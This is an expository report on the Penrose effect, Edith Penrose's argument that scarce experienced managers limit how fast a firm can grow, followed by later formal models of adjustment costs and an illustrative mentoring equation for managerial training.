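# The Penrose effect and managerial limits on how fast firms can grow

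## Growth rate and size: the question Penrose asked

The Penrose effect is the slowing of a firm's growth because experienced managers are scarce and take time to develop. It is named after Edith Penrose (1914–1996), an American-born British economist who made the argument in her 1959 book *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm*. An experienced manager, in her sense, has worked inside the firm and with its team long enough to plan and decide for it, so a long career in business is not enough by itself. Penrose argued that the supply of such managers limits how fast a firm can expand in any one period, but not how large it can eventually become.

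Artificial intelligence (AI) has raised Penrose's question again. A firm needs months or years to train human managers, but it might be able to copy an AI manager.

### A limit on size and a limit on speed

A limit on a firm's size is different from a limit on how fast it can grow. A limit on size works through average cost, which is the total cost of production divided by the number of units produced. Average cost falls up to some scale because a bigger firm can spread the cost of its machinery and research over more output. If it starts to rise again beyond, say, 10,000 employees, larger firms have higher average costs than their smaller rivals and lose business to them. Firms should therefore settle at about 10,000 employees, but the limit on size doesn't determine how quickly they get there.

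A limit on how fast a firm can grow is a limit on its growth rate, the proportional change in its size over a period, usually a year. Economists usually measure size by employment. Suppose that two firms, one with 100 staff and the other with 10,000, can each grow by at most 20% a year. In the coming year the small firm can add 20 people and the large firm 2,000. If both keep growing at the maximum, a firm that starts with N staff has N × 1.2^t after t years, and doubles in a little under four years. The small firm reaches 10,000 staff after about 25 years, by which time the large firm employs a million. The small firm would need about 48 years to reach 10,000 with a ceiling of 10% a year, and fewer than 14 with a ceiling of 40%. A firm can eventually reach any size under all three ceilings, but it takes much longer under a lower one.

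If the same two firms had a size limit of 10,000 people but no limit on how fast they could grow, the small firm could hire 9,900 people within a year, while the large firm could not hire anyone.

The 20% figure and the assumption that it applies equally to both firms are only illustrations. A common percentage would make sense if the large firm also had about a hundred times as many people able to plan an expansion and absorb the newcomers. A firm could also face limits on both its growth rate and its size, so evidence about one limit is of little use in judging the other. For example, a giant company's continued growth at 5% a year is evidence against a cap on size at its present scale, but it doesn't show whether the company could have grown at 30%.

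Penrose was mainly interested in how fast firms grow. Mahoney (2009) writes in *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959) Dynamic Resource-Based Approach* that her book deals with the growth of firms "and only incidentally with their size". Pitelis (2009), in *Edith Penrose’s ‘The Theory of the Growth of the Firm’*, describes a conclusion she did draw about the sizes of firms across an economy. If large firms cannot expand at will, they cannot take up every opportunity that a growing economy offers, so they leave profitable gaps, which Penrose called "interstices", to smaller firms. A company that grows 5% a year in an industry growing 8% loses market share even though it is getting bigger.

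### What the theory of the 1950s covered

Economists in the 1950s explained the size of firms with what they called the theory of the firm. In this theory, a firm makes a given product, knows what each level of output would cost, and chooses the most profitable output. Pitelis quotes Penrose's summary, in which the firm's "optimum size" is the lowest point on the average cost curve for that product. Growth in this theory means only making more of the given products.

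*Fritz Machlup's Methodology and The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (Connell, 2007) describes the method of comparing equilibria as practised by Fritz Machlup, the economist who supervised Penrose's doctorate. An economist using it starts from an equilibrium, introduces a change in demand or cost, and works out the adjustment to a new equilibrium. The economist could conclude, for example, that a higher price should take a firm from 1,000 units a week to 5,000. But the method doesn't specify how long the adjustment takes, so the same reasoning fits an expansion that takes a month and one that takes twenty years. The work that takes time, such as planning the new plant or finding and training its staff, happens inside the firm between the two equilibria.

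Penrose said in a 1984 lecture at Uppsala that the economists' firm "had no 'insides', so to speak". She had wanted to know whether "something inherent in the very nature of any firm" necessarily limited its rate of growth. Michie and Oughton (2024) quote the lecture at length in *Edith Penrose’s influence on economic analysis, strategic management and political economy*.

The older theory did include management, as a reason for average cost to rise. One chief executive can oversee only so much, so coordination should become more expensive beyond some scale. *Is the Most Unproductive Firm the Foundation of the Most Efficient Economy?* (Lazonick, 2020), a paper hostile to the whole approach, describes this "managerial limit" as the point where rising cost holds the firm back. Penrose accepted that costs must rise eventually if managers learn nothing new and keep working in the same way. But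 she objected, in a passage Connell quotes, that real firms divide up and decentralize the work of management as they grow. Lazonick points to the multidivisional structure, in which each line of business has its own managers under a common head office. Large American companies adopted it between the 1920s and the 1950s and went on growing. Their history makes it hard to name a size at which management must fail, though it does not prove that every firm can reorganize its way past every difficulty of scale. Penrose applied the managerial limit to a firm's rate of growth instead of its size.

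Evidence on the cost of size was also poor. Smith (1955), in *Survey of the Empirical Evidence on Economies of Scale*, found that the available studies supported only "indefinite and disappointing" generalizations. Smith suspected that the question was partly at fault, because the theory relates cost to the output of one uniform product, whereas real firms change what they make as they grow. In one of Smith's examples, a comparison of fourteen American tyre manufacturers, the four largest spent 65 cents (69%) more than the other ten on selling and administration for one standard car tyre. Large firms may cost more to run, or they may have been selling a different product, a tyre with a nationally advertised name, in which case the figures are not comparable.

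Penrose wrote that she had no quarrel with the theory, which explained prices and output, "so long as it cultivates its own garden and we cultivate ours". The Oxford economist P. W. S. Andrews did not accept this division. In a 1961 review of her book, quoted by Pitelis, he complained that a theory of the growth of firms ought to include their economic environment, and that Penrose had excluded the structure of industries from the start. The complaint has some force, because an internal limit on growth makes no difference to a firm whose customers would not support faster growth anyway.

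### How Penrose came to the question

Edith Penrose, born Edith Tilton, grew up in California and took a degree in economics at Berkeley in 1936. During the Second World War she worked as a researcher for the International Labour Office and then for the American ambassador in London. In 1947 her husband, the economist Ernest Penrose, became a professor at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, and she began graduate work there under Machlup, an émigré from Vienna. She finished her doctoral thesis, on the international patent system, in 1951.

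Penrose then turned to firms, more or less by chance. Machlup and G. H. Evans, the head of the economics department, had won a grant from the Merrill Foundation to study how business firms grow. According to Langlois (2024), in *Edith Penrose*, most of the project was empirical, and Penrose's part was to supply the theory. She later told an interviewer that she had had no special interest in firms but needed to earn some money. She said it took her nine months of reading and thinking to realise that the theory she had trained in was not relevant to the problem.

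Penrose spent the summer of 1954 inside the Hercules Powder Company, which an American court had split off from the explosives maker Du Pont in 1911 and which had since become a large chemical producer. "Limits to the Growth and Size of Firms", published in the *American Economic Review* in 1955, outlined her argument. It dealt with the incentives and limits inside the firm and left aside growth that comes from lucky events outside it. Connell has studied the letters that Penrose and Machlup exchanged that year while she drafted her book. In November Machlup urged her to confine the theory to "managerial, entrepreneurial, and executive services", arguing that too narrow a generalization is safer than too wide a one. Penrose would have preferred a broader definition. The book, published in 1959, covers the use of all kinds of resources, but its argument about the rate of growth is based on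 managers.

Penrose completed the Hercules study in 1956 and meant it to be part of the book, but she left it out to save space and published it separately in the *Business History Review* as *The Growth of the Firm* (1960). In the study, she argued that a firm's available resources limit its expansion, while the resources it is not fully using push it to expand and largely determine in which direction. Demand for the firm's products may dominate in the short term. Over a longer period, Penrose thought, separating the influence of demand from that of supply becomes arbitrary, since a firm can look for new markets for what it already knows how to do.

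Langlois retells an episode from the study that shows what Penrose had in mind. During the war, Hercules developed a cellulose gum to replace a lubricant that had become unavailable. The company was sure that the gum had other uses but did not know what they were, so it advertised in the trade press and challenged potential customers to find some. Companies in many unrelated lines of business were soon buying it. The story is good evidence about the direction in which a firm grows but weaker evidence about speed, because nobody can observe how fast Hercules would have grown with twice as many experienced managers. The book never mentions Hercules, and Penrose left others to test her theory, though she suggested where they might look.

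After 1959 Penrose taught in London and later in France, and wrote mostly about the oil industry and multinational companies. Langlois counts more than 46,000 citations of the book in Google's index, the great majority in work on management and strategy. Leading textbooks on the economics of industry left her out.

### The firm, its managers and two ways of growing

To ask what limits a firm from within, Penrose defined the firm as both an administrative organization and a collection of productive resources. In an administrative organization, people carry out the firm's own plans under a common authority. The firm extends as far as this coordination does. A car maker that buys its brakes from a supplier deals with the supplier through the market, but if it makes them in its own workshop, a manager plans the work and gives the instructions. The firm's resources include its buildings and machines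 as well as the people who work for it. Penrose restricted her analysis to incorporated industrial firms that operate for private profit and that the state does not regulate.

Neither part of the definition mentions a product. A firm that switches from making explosives to making plastics remains the same firm, with many of the same people and much of its old equipment. This is one reason Penrose did not think demand for a particular product could determine a firm's final size. She also distinguished economies of size, which a firm has because it is large, from economies of growth, which a firm of any size can have. A firm with an idle laboratory or a half-used sales force can take on a new line of business more cheaply than one that would have to build them from nothing.

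Penrose distinguished a resource from the services it can provide. A lathe is a resource, and the cutting it does is a service. The distinction matters more for managers, because their number is a poor guide to what they can do for an expansion. Managerial services are the work managers can supply in a given period. Suppose two firms each have ten equally able managers, and the existing business takes up nine-tenths of their working week at one firm and half at the other. The less busy firm has five times as much managerial time to spend on growing. The value of managers' time also depends on what they know about the firm.

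Firms can grow organically, by hiring and building, or acquisitively, by buying other firms. If a company with 10,000 employees recruits 2,000 more during a year, it has grown organically by 20%. It can record the same 20% in a day by buying a company with 2,000 employees. The purchase adds no jobs to the economy, and the people who arrive with it already have managers who know them and their work. Penrose therefore treated the two separately, taking expansion without mergers first, and she regarded the wish to obtain another firm's productive services as one motive for buying it. Measured only by the change in total employment, the recruitment and the purchase are equally fast, although they make very different demands on the company's existing managers.

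## Penrose's case that experienced managers limit growth

"Expansion Without Merger: The Receding Managerial Limit", the fourth chapter of Penrose's 1959 book, deals with organic growth. Penrose argues that the time of a firm's existing managers limits this growth, because the firm cannot get more of it within a given period, however much money it has.

According to Connell, Penrose considered three possible limits on a firm's growth: the ability of its managers, the markets in which it buys and sells, and uncertainty about the future. She did not think markets set a general limit, because a firm can change its products and there are profitable openings somewhere in the economy. Uncertainty makes a firm cautious, but the firm can reduce it by gathering more information before it invests. It needs staff to collect that information and managers who know the firm to judge it. Penrose therefore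 argued that uncertainty limits expansion only to the extent that the firm lacks managerial services.

Penrose's dismissal of markets as a limit on growth is the least secure part of this reasoning, since an opening somewhere in the economy may be no use to a particular firm. After the Second World War, polystyrene, a cheap plastic made from petrochemicals, began to displace one of the main plastics that Hercules supplied. Penrose reported that Hercules could not take up polystyrene because it had little experience of petrochemicals, while many of its competitors had gained theirs during the war. She counted this as a limit inside the firm, but an economist could equally call it a fall in demand for what Hercules knew how to make.

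### Why a firm cannot hire experienced managers

For a firm to grow, somebody has to decide what to make and where, find the money, and fit the plan around the existing business. Tan and Mahoney (2007), in *The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries*, quote Penrose's view that experienced managers must "at least know and approve" the firm's plans and operations, even if they do not control every detail. This follows from her definition of a firm as an organization under a common authority. Under that definition, a company that gives strangers money to run a business as they please is investing rather than growing.

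Managers can approve a plan quickly without checking it, but to check it properly they have to know things like whether the factory can spare its chief engineer for six months, or whether people who sell to mining companies could also sell to paint makers. An able manager from another company would not know these things. The firm could not give newcomers a manual either, because Penrose thought decision-making inside a firm was too complex to write down as a "blueprint". Newcomers have to learn "the best way of doing things in the particular set of circumstances" they find at the firm.

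Managers also make decisions together. In Mahoney's summary, an administrative group is more than a collection of individuals because its members have worked together, which is the only way teamwork develops. Robin Marris, an economist who knew Penrose and also wrote about the growth of firms, was reminded of his father's remark that troop reinforcements need time to learn each other's ways. Even when a firm hires able people, it has to turn them into experienced managers itself.

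Bringing in new managers takes up the time of the existing ones, whom the firm needs "even to greet, let alone to install and instruct" the newcomers. Tan and Mahoney describe the process as mentoring. Much of what newcomers have to learn is tacit, meaning that people know how to do it but can't easily explain it, so they have to work face to face with existing managers. Newcomers also learn by doing the job, so a new manager with nothing to plan gains little experience of planning. The existing managers' plans determine how many suitable jobs there are.

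The same difficulty arises when an organization opens a new branch. *The Penrose Effect and Emerging Technologies* starts from Penrose's point that a list of job descriptions is not enough to set one up. It recommends staffing the branch partly with experienced people, who bring the organization's methods with them. Its example is the German air service, which doubled in size at the end of the First World War. When an organization doubles, newcomers make up at least half of it. Each experienced member who moves to a new unit leaves fewer people in the old one to teach its newcomers.

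Existing managers therefore limit growth now and in the future. The firm can expand this year only as far as they can plan, and next year it will have only as many new experienced managers as they had time to train. Penrose called the limit "fundamental and inescapable". In her 1960 article on Hercules, she wrote that it would hold even if the firm could obtain every other resource in the market. She thought it also applied to growth by acquisition, although buying other firms allows faster growth.

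A hypothetical retail chain has 80 shops and 100 experienced managers. Each shop needs one manager full time, which leaves 20 to work on expansion. Each new shop takes a year of an experienced manager's time to plan, and training its new staff takes another year and a half. The chain can therefore open eight shops a year, a growth rate of 10%, with eight managers' time going to planning and twelve managers' time to training. It could not open more even if it had enough money for 30.

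### Why the limit recedes

Suppose that ten of the newcomers have become experienced managers by the end of the year. The chain now has 110 experienced managers and 88 shops, which leaves 22 managers free to work on expansion, enough to open almost nine shops instead of eight. Penrose called the limit "receding" because an expansion that is out of reach this year may be possible next year. In this example, the chain can open more shops each year, but its maximum growth rate stays at 10%. That rate would rise if each shop, old or new, took less of the managers' time.

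Penrose expected some savings in managers' time. Managers plan a new factory only once, so when it is running they can spend that time on something else. She called this the release of managerial services. Tan and Mahoney add that a firm develops routines for recurring problems, so a question that once took a week of discussion may no longer need an experienced manager. Experienced managers also get better at their work as they handle new projects.

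The decentralization that lets large firms keep growing also depends on learning. In a passage that Connell quotes, Penrose pointed out that some of the managerial services decentralization requires become available only after people have gained experience of the organization. A firm that wants to free its managers by reorganizing may therefore have to wait until its people have gained that experience.

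A firm has a reason to grow once its managers have time to spare. It pays their salaries anyway, so putting them on a new project costs little extra, and their knowledge of the firm is worth less to any other employer. Penrose expected a firm that wanted long-run profits to look for work for these managers. At the end of the First World War, Hercules, for example, had far more plant, staff and money than the shrunken market for explosives could use. It had already been experimenting with nitrocellulose, a raw material for explosives, as an ingredient of other products such as lacquer and film. By 1923 it was firmly established in the new business, and its annual output rose from 100,000 pounds in 1918 to 28 million in 1944.

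Spare managerial services thus encourage a firm to grow, and a shortage holds it back. Hercules's nitrocellulose story illustrates the first effect, but we can't tell from it how much the managers alone mattered, because Hercules also had idle plant and money.

Lazonick reads Penrose's whole book as a theory of organizational learning. People in a firm learn together how to make the best use of its resources, which none of them could do alone. They cannot learn everything at once because they build on what they learned before. The firm can then use what it has learned in one line of business to enter another. In Lazonick's view, this is how firms overcome the managerial limit that the older theory placed on their size. He stresses what learning makes possible more than how fast it can happen, but if people cannot learn everything at once, his reading also supports a limit on speed.

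Lazonick also cites the American conglomerates of the 1960s, which bought companies in unrelated industries, believing that a good manager could manage anything. They collapsed in the 1970s and 1980s because, he argues, they had become unmanageable. Their failure fits Penrose's view that general managerial skill is not enough. It is weaker evidence about how long managers need to learn a business, because the conglomerates grew by acquisition and may have bought companies their managers would never have understood.

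### Personal knowledge, team experience and planning work

Penrose's argument combines personal knowledge, team experience and planning work. These usually go together, but a firm can have plenty of one and be short of another.

Personal knowledge is what one manager knows about the firm, such as which machines break down, which customers pay late and why an earlier project failed. The manager can use it when working alone, can write some of it down for others, and keeps it after leaving the firm.

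Team experience is what managers gain by working with each other. A finance director learns that the head of production always promises deliveries a month too early, and the head of production learns which costs the finance director will question. Neither could use this experience with a stranger. A team of ten managers contains 45 pairs of colleagues. If five newcomers join, the team grows by half, but the number of pairs more than doubles to 105. The 60 new pairs have not worked together before, though not all of them need to work closely.

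Planning work is the effort that a particular project takes even when the managers know the firm and each other well. Managers who have worked together for 20 years still have to find a site for each new factory, choose its suppliers and decide what to do if sales are poor. Later in the book Penrose wrote that the managerial services needed for each dollar of expansion depend on the kind of expansion, its relation to the firm's existing activities and markets, and the method the firm uses. A chain's first shop abroad needs much more planning than the fiftieth shop it builds to the same design.

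A manager who moves from a company's factory in Leeds to its factory in Bristol knows the company but has little experience working with the new colleagues. Five managers who join together from a competitor have experience as a team but don't know their new employer. A long-serving board may have both kinds of experience and still be unable to take on a second large project, because planning the first takes up all its time.

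A firm needs managers with personal knowledge, experience of working as a team, and time for planning, and if it is short of one of these, it may gain nothing from more of another. Good records spread personal knowledge but don't give managers experience of working together. Keeping a group together preserves its team experience but doesn't reduce the planning work. Extra managers help with the planning only if they can divide it between them. Five people can each look for a site in a different city, but someone still has to compare the five proposals and decide how many the firm can afford.

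Penrose's point that existing managers must instruct newcomers is mainly about personal knowledge and team experience. Her point that existing managers must know and approve the firm's plans is largely about the work of planning, although they need personal knowledge to judge the plans well.

### Growing faster than the limit

A firm can always hire more people than its managers have time to train. Mahoney reports Penrose's warning that a firm's efficiency will suffer if it expands, deliberately or by accident, faster than its people can gain experience of each other and of the firm. Tan and Mahoney explain that managers who are busy with a rapid expansion have little time for mentoring, so the firm develops fewer new managers and its growth is likely to stall in the next period.

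Suppose the retail chain opens 16 shops in the first year instead of eight. Planning them takes up 16 of its 20 available managers, and the other four have time to train only about three newcomers, instead of ten. The chain starts its second year with 96 shops and about 103 experienced managers, which leaves seven to work on expansion. If it now plans and trains properly, it can open about three shops, and its growth rate falls from 20% to 3%. A chain that had kept to 10% a year would overtake it during the third year. This assumes the 16 new shops run as well as the old ones, which is optimistic when so few of their staff have had proper training. The chain may still have been right to hurry if, for example, a competitor was about to take the best sites.

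Calling the limit "inescapable" seems odd if a firm can exceed it by accepting higher costs. Planning comes closest to setting a fixed maximum, because managers cannot usefully approve plans they have not had time to read. Training sets a looser limit, since a firm can hire people it cannot fully train and put up with their mistakes. Economists who turned the argument into equations treated the limit mainly as a cost that rises with the growth rate.

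Langlois notes that the early economists who used Penrose's work took from it only the idea that management must constrain a firm's growth rate, and not her account of how firms learn and find uses for their spare resources. Penrose kept some distance from their interpretation. In her foreword to the 1995 edition of the book, she referred to "the so-called 'Penrose curve'", which economists had derived from her argument, and remarked that people had applied it in many contexts, including, to her surprise, farming. Her own analysis had covered only industrial firms, but she did not reject the wider uses in that remark.

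### Whether the argument is true by definition

Part of the argument is true by definition. In Penrose's terms, an expansion in which the existing managers have no part is not an expansion of the firm. Every expansion must therefore take some of their time, and because that time is limited, so is the firm's growth. In Mahoney's paraphrase, it is "self-evident" that a firm cannot hire experienced managers in the market. If an experienced manager is by definition someone who has already worked inside the firm, nobody could observe a firm hiring one from outside.

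But the definitions do not determine how much of managers' time an expansion takes. If managers could approve a new factory in an afternoon and a newcomer became fully useful within a week, the limit would exist but rarely matter. If training took three years, the limit could hold back even ordinary firms. The claim worth testing is that managers' time runs out before customers or money do, and that firms cannot easily get by with less of it.

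Penrose sometimes made this claim harder to test by interpreting managerial limits broadly. Hercules grew from 1,000 employees in 1913 to 11,365 in 1956, an average of just under 6% a year, and paid for nearly all of its growth from its own earnings. Its reluctance to raise money elsewhere may have slowed its growth. In her article on the company, Penrose wrote that a conservative attitude to financing should count as a limit on the firm's supply of productive services, which for her included the work of entrepreneurs. But if a refusal to borrow counts as a shortage of entrepreneurial services, almost any slow growth with causes inside the firm will seem to confirm the theory. The claim is easier to test if it covers only the time of experienced managers.

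Machlup's method suggests how economists might test the managerial limit. As Connell explains, Machlup thought economists did not need to verify a theory's basic assumptions separately. They could check whether a change in circumstances led to the result the theory predicted, and Penrose's argument follows the same pattern. The change would be in the supply of experienced managers, and the predicted result would be a change in the firm's growth.

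Suppose a competitor hires away a third of a company's experienced managers in one month, while the company's orders and credit do not fall. If Penrose was right, the company's expansion should slow down until it has trained replacements. If the company instead hired replacements from outside and kept growing at the same rate with no loss of efficiency, that would be evidence against her theory. One such case would not be conclusive, because the company may have had more managers than it needed, but many such cases would be hard to explain that way.

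Researchers can more easily compare firms with one another, but the results are harder to interpret. Penrose's argument implies that a firm with spare managerial services should grow faster than a similar firm without them if both have the same opportunities. Outsiders can often count a firm's managers, but they can rarely see how those managers spend their time. A firm that expects to grow may also hire managers in advance, so its good prospects could explain both its larger number of managers and its growth.

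Several statistical studies have looked at whether firms' growth slows after they expand rapidly. A slowdown would fit Penrose's argument, but it could also happen because a firm had finished an unusually large order. Continued growth would not necessarily contradict her, since the firm might have trained enough managers as it grew. Stronger evidence against her would come from firms that grew quickly for several years with managers hired mostly from outside, spent little of their existing managers' time training them, and became no less efficient.

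## The economists' version: growing faster costs more

Penrose's argument can be read as setting a ceiling on growth. With a ceiling of 10% a year, a firm would pay nothing extra to grow at 9%, and it could not grow at 11% however much it spent. The economists who put her argument into equations in the 1960s mostly replaced the ceiling with a cost curve. In their version, a firm can grow at 11%, or even 30%, but each further percentage point costs more than the one before. The firm raises its growth rate until another point would cost more than it is worth.

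### Marris and the firm run by its managers

Robin Marris gave the Penrose effect its name in *The Economic Theory of Managerial Capitalism* (1964). He wanted to explain how fast a large corporation grows when salaried managers run it and scattered shareholders own it. Such managers may care more about growth than profit, since a bigger company usually gives them more pay and standing. But they cannot ignore profit, because disappointed shareholders may sell to a buyer who would replace the managers. In Marris's model, a company's long-run growth rate depends on its financial and market environment as well as on what its managers want. He later revisited the model in *Managerial Capitalism in Retrospect*.

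A growing company needs more customers, and Marris expected it to find them largely by bringing out new products. It also needs capital, which comes mainly from profit. If p is profit as a share of capital, and each dollar of profit can finance α dollars of new capital, then capital can grow at the rate g = αp. But growth also reduces profit. New products cost money to develop and advertise, and a company that brings them out quickly has to rely on newly hired managers, who make more mistakes. In Marris's model, the Penrose effect is this loss of managerial efficiency.

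Suppose that a company would earn 18% on its capital if it did not grow, that each percentage point of growth lowers that return by one point, and that half of all profit goes into new capital. The company can then grow at 6% a year, because at that rate it earns 12% and reinvests half. If growth did not reduce profit, it could grow at 9%. The Penrose effect does not account for the whole three-point difference, because some of the lost profit goes to advertising and product development.

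### Uzawa's Penrose function

The Japanese economist Hirofumi Uzawa reached the same idea while studying whole economies. In *An Interview with Hirofumi Uzawa* (Okuno-Fujiwara and Shell, 2008), he recalled taking it to Richard Kahn, a Cambridge economist who had worked closely with John Maynard Keynes, in about 1965. Kahn searched his old notebooks and found numerical examples in which he had worked out something similar. According to Uzawa, Kahn suggested calling it the Penrose effect. Marris's book was already out and Marris also taught at Cambridge, so Kahn may have been repeating a name he had heard there. HET Website's *Hirofumi Uzawa, 1928-2014* lists the two papers that followed, "The Penrose Effect and Economic Growth" (1968) and "Time Preference and the Penrose Effect in a Two-Class Model of Economic Growth" (1969).

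Keynes had argued that firms invest up to the point where the return on further investment falls to the rate of interest. Uzawa thought this argument needed the Penrose effect. If a firm could add any amount of capacity overnight at the same cost per unit, the return would not fall just because the firm was investing quickly. He pointed out that an investor can rearrange a portfolio of financial assets overnight, but a firm can change its productive capacity only by investing over time.

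Uzawa's *Intergenerational Equity and Dynamic Duality Principles* (2002) defines the Penrose function, φ(A, k), as the amount added to the capital stock in a given period, where A is investment and k is the existing stock. The function rises with investment, but each further unit of investment adds less than the one before (∂φ/∂A > 0, ∂²φ/∂A² < 0).

The relation can also run in the other direction, from growth to the investment it requires. Uzawa (1975), in *Optimum Investment in Social Overhead Capital*, used this form, in which investment per unit of capital rises with the growth rate, and rises more steeply the faster the growth. A simple curve with this shape is g + 5g², where g is the growth rate. The term g pays for the new capital itself, and 5g² is the extra cost of adding it quickly. If wear and tear is left out, a firm on this curve gets the following growth from its investment:

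| Investment, as a share of capital | Growth rate | Gain from the last 5 points of investment |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.1% | 4.1 points |
| 10% | 7.3% | 3.2 points |
| 15% | 10.0% | 2.7 points |
| 20% | 12.4% | 2.4 points |

Uzawa compared the process to eating. A body has to digest food before it can grow, and it does not grow in proportion to the amount it eats. Similarly, a firm can buy machines and build factories without increasing its capacity in proportion. He thought of capital as a rough index of everything that enables a firm to produce, including its organization as well as its machinery.

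Okuno-Fujiwara and Shell asked Uzawa whether the Penrose effect was simply the cost of adjusting capital, and he answered that it was different. He saw an adjustment cost as something a firm acquires and then loses in the process, whereas the Penrose effect concerned an organization that takes time to absorb what it has acquired. He accepted that, technically, a cost of adjustment roughly captured the idea.

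Uzawa also applied the Penrose effect much more widely than Penrose did. His 1975 paper is about what he called social overhead capital, which includes roads, bridges, ports, air and water. He thought this kind of capital was generally hard to reproduce, while private investment turned into private capital "without much difficulty". A country that tries to build all its roads in one year may run short of engineers, gravel or land. The same curve describes this difficulty, even though it need not involve a firm's experienced managers.

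### Adjustment costs in the theory of investment

Economists in the United States were meanwhile trying to explain why firms change their capacity so slowly. In the simplest theory of investment, a firm works out how much capital it wants at current prices and acquires it at once, but real firms often take years. Robert Eisner and Robert Strotz suggested in 1963 that rapid change itself has a cost. Economists call this an adjustment cost, meaning the output or money a firm loses by changing its size quickly.

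In *Adjustment Costs and the Theory of Supply* (1967), Robert Lucas made the difficulty of changing capital part of the problem that a profit-seeking firm has to solve. This let him work out how an industry responds when demand rises once, when demand starts rising at a different rate, or when input prices change. He could also work out how long an expansion should take, which Machlup's method of comparing equilibria had left open.

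Adjustment costs make a firm expand gradually only if they are convex, meaning that each further point of growth costs more than the last. On the curve in the table above, growing by 10% in one year costs an extra 5% of the firm's capital. Growing by 5% in each of two years costs an extra 1.25% each time, or about 2.5% in all, so the firm saves about half of the adjustment cost by taking twice as long. If every point of growth cost the same, spreading the expansion out would save nothing.

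Treadway (1970), in *Adjustment costs and variable inputs in the theory of the competitive firm*, treated the cost of growing faster as arising inside the firm. Installing new capital takes people and equipment away from production, so a new machine costs its purchase price plus the output lost during installation. Penrose's argument fits this description well, because experienced managers teaching newcomers have less time to run the existing business. Other adjustment costs arise outside the firm. A machine maker may charge extra for quick delivery, which also makes fast growth expensive but doesn't involve the customer's managers.

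Lucas and Prescott (1971), in *Investment Under Uncertainty*, studied an industry in which demand shifts at random. Their firms' capital changes from one period to the next according to

k(next period) = k × h(x/k),

where k is capital now and x is investment. The function h rises with investment per unit of capital, but less and less steeply, as in Uzawa's version. Lucas and Prescott also assumed that h has an upper bound. However much a firm invests, it cannot grow beyond that bound in one period. Their model therefore has both a rising cost and a ceiling.

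Lucas and Prescott offered two explanations for the shape of h. The same machines may make a better plant if the firm assembles them more slowly, or each unit of capacity may cost more when the firm adds a lot at once. Neither explanation involves managers. They acknowledged that adjustment costs served mainly to make the model fit the "observed, gradual changes in capital stocks". The gradual growth of real firms is therefore weak evidence for adjustment costs, since economists introduced these costs to reproduce that growth.

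### Doing in one year what normally takes two

In *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (1989), Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool, of the French business school INSEAD, used a similar idea to explain why competitors cannot quickly copy a successful firm. They point out that a firm cannot buy some of the things it needs, such as a reputation for honesty or the loyalty of its dealers, and that it has to develop skills specific to the firm through training and work. They compare such an asset to the water in a bathtub. The firm can open the tap further at any moment, but the level takes time to rise.

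The time matters because of what Dierickx and Cool call time compression diseconomies, the extra cost of building up an asset in less time. Suppose a company gains a certain amount of know-how by spending $10 million a year on research for two years. If it spent $20 million in a single year, it would gain less, so it would have to spend more than $20 million to gain the same know-how in that year. Dierickx and Cool compare this to business students, who may not learn as much on a one-year course as on a two-year course even if the school doubles everything except the time.

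Dierickx and Cool say that this is the same mechanism as convex adjustment costs. Both follow from the law of diminishing returns. When one input is fixed, in this case time, adding more of the others brings smaller and smaller gains. Their student and lawn examples only illustrate the idea, but for research they cite studies from the 1960s and observe that "crash" programmes are typically less effective than slower ones. They write that many assets do not behave this way, and evidence about research spending cannot settle whether experienced managers do.

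They also describe an opposing effect. A firm that already has a lot of an asset often finds it easier to add more, as when a laboratory with much know-how makes further discoveries. The same is true of experienced managers, because a firm with more of them can train more newcomers. This helps explain why Penrose's limit applies to a firm's percentage growth and not to the number of people it adds.

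### The mentoring model

In *The Managerial Limitation to the Growth of Firms* (*Economic Journal*, 1980), Slater returned to managers as the source of the limit. A short equation can show how mentoring alone might set a maximum rate of growth. This model is this report's own illustration and does not come from Slater or the other economists.

Suppose that a firm has M experienced managers, who can spare a share s of their working time for mentoring. Between them they have sM manager-years a year to give. Making one newcomer an experienced manager takes τ (tau) manager-years of their time, so the firm can produce sM/τ new experienced managers a year. Dividing by M gives the fastest rate at which their number can grow:

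g = s/τ

If each manager can look after only so many other staff, the firm as a whole cannot keep growing faster than the maximum rate at which its management can grow. If managers spend a fifth of their time on mentoring (s = 0.2) and each newcomer takes half a manager-year (τ = 0.5), that maximum is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, or 40% a year. A firm with 100 experienced managers can then train new ones at a rate of 40 a year, and one with 1,000 can train them at a rate of 400 a year. The maximum percentage is the same at any size because M cancels out of the equation.

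The retail chain from the previous section fits the same equation. Its 100 managers spent 12 manager-years on training and produced ten new experienced managers, so s was 0.12, τ was 1.2 and the maximum was 10%. The chain could raise its maximum to 20% by halving the time each newcomer takes or by doubling the time its managers spend on mentoring. If τ were close to zero, mentoring would hardly limit growth.

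If a share d of managers leaves each year, the firm has to replace them before it can expand, and its maximum growth rate falls to s/τ − d. If a tenth of managers leave each year, the firm with a maximum of 40% can grow at only 30%, and the retail chain cannot grow at all.

The equation so far assumes that newcomers can begin to mentor as soon as they have finished their own training. They may in fact need a further L years of experience first. In that case, the mentors who become available this year are people who finished their training L years ago, when the firm was smaller. In a firm that grows steadily at the rate g, the number then was e^(−gL) times the number now, so the maximum becomes

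g = (s/τ)e^(−gL)

Because g appears on both sides, the easiest way to solve the equation is by trial and error. With s/τ still at 0.4, the maximum falls from 40% to about 30% if L is one year, to about 25% if it is two, and to about 17% if it is five. (These are continuously compounded rates. Over twelve months, 100 managers would become about 149 at 40% and 135 at 30%.)

The delay also weakens the effect of faster training. Without a delay, halving τ doubles the maximum growth rate from 40% to 80%. With a one-year delay, halving τ raises the maximum only from 30% to 49%. The entry on time compression diseconomies in the *Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management* makes a related distinction between constraints on how much a firm can absorb and the length of one cycle of accumulation. In the mentoring model, s/τ describes how much the firm can absorb, and L lengthens the cycle.

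The mentoring model leaves out the time managers spend planning the expansion and the team experience that each newcomer disrupts. It also treats people as either fully trained or untrained, although real firms often rely on partly trained people.

### Choosing how fast to grow

In the mentoring model, s is fixed, but a real firm can shift managers' time from its existing business to mentoring. Growing at the rate g requires managers to spend a share gτ of their time on newcomers. They will probably give up their least useful meetings first and more valuable work later, so the firm's losses rise faster than its growth rate. A convex cost therefore replaces the ceiling on growth. If the loss rises with the square of the time managers spend on mentoring, it is proportional to τ²g².

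Another invented example shows how a firm might choose its growth rate when it faces such a cost. Each dollar of the firm's capital earns π dollars a year before any spending on growth. To grow at rate g, the firm spends g dollars on new capital for each dollar it already has, and loses another ag²/2 as an adjustment cost. The number a measures how steeply the cost rises. The owners receive what is left, π − g − ag²/2.

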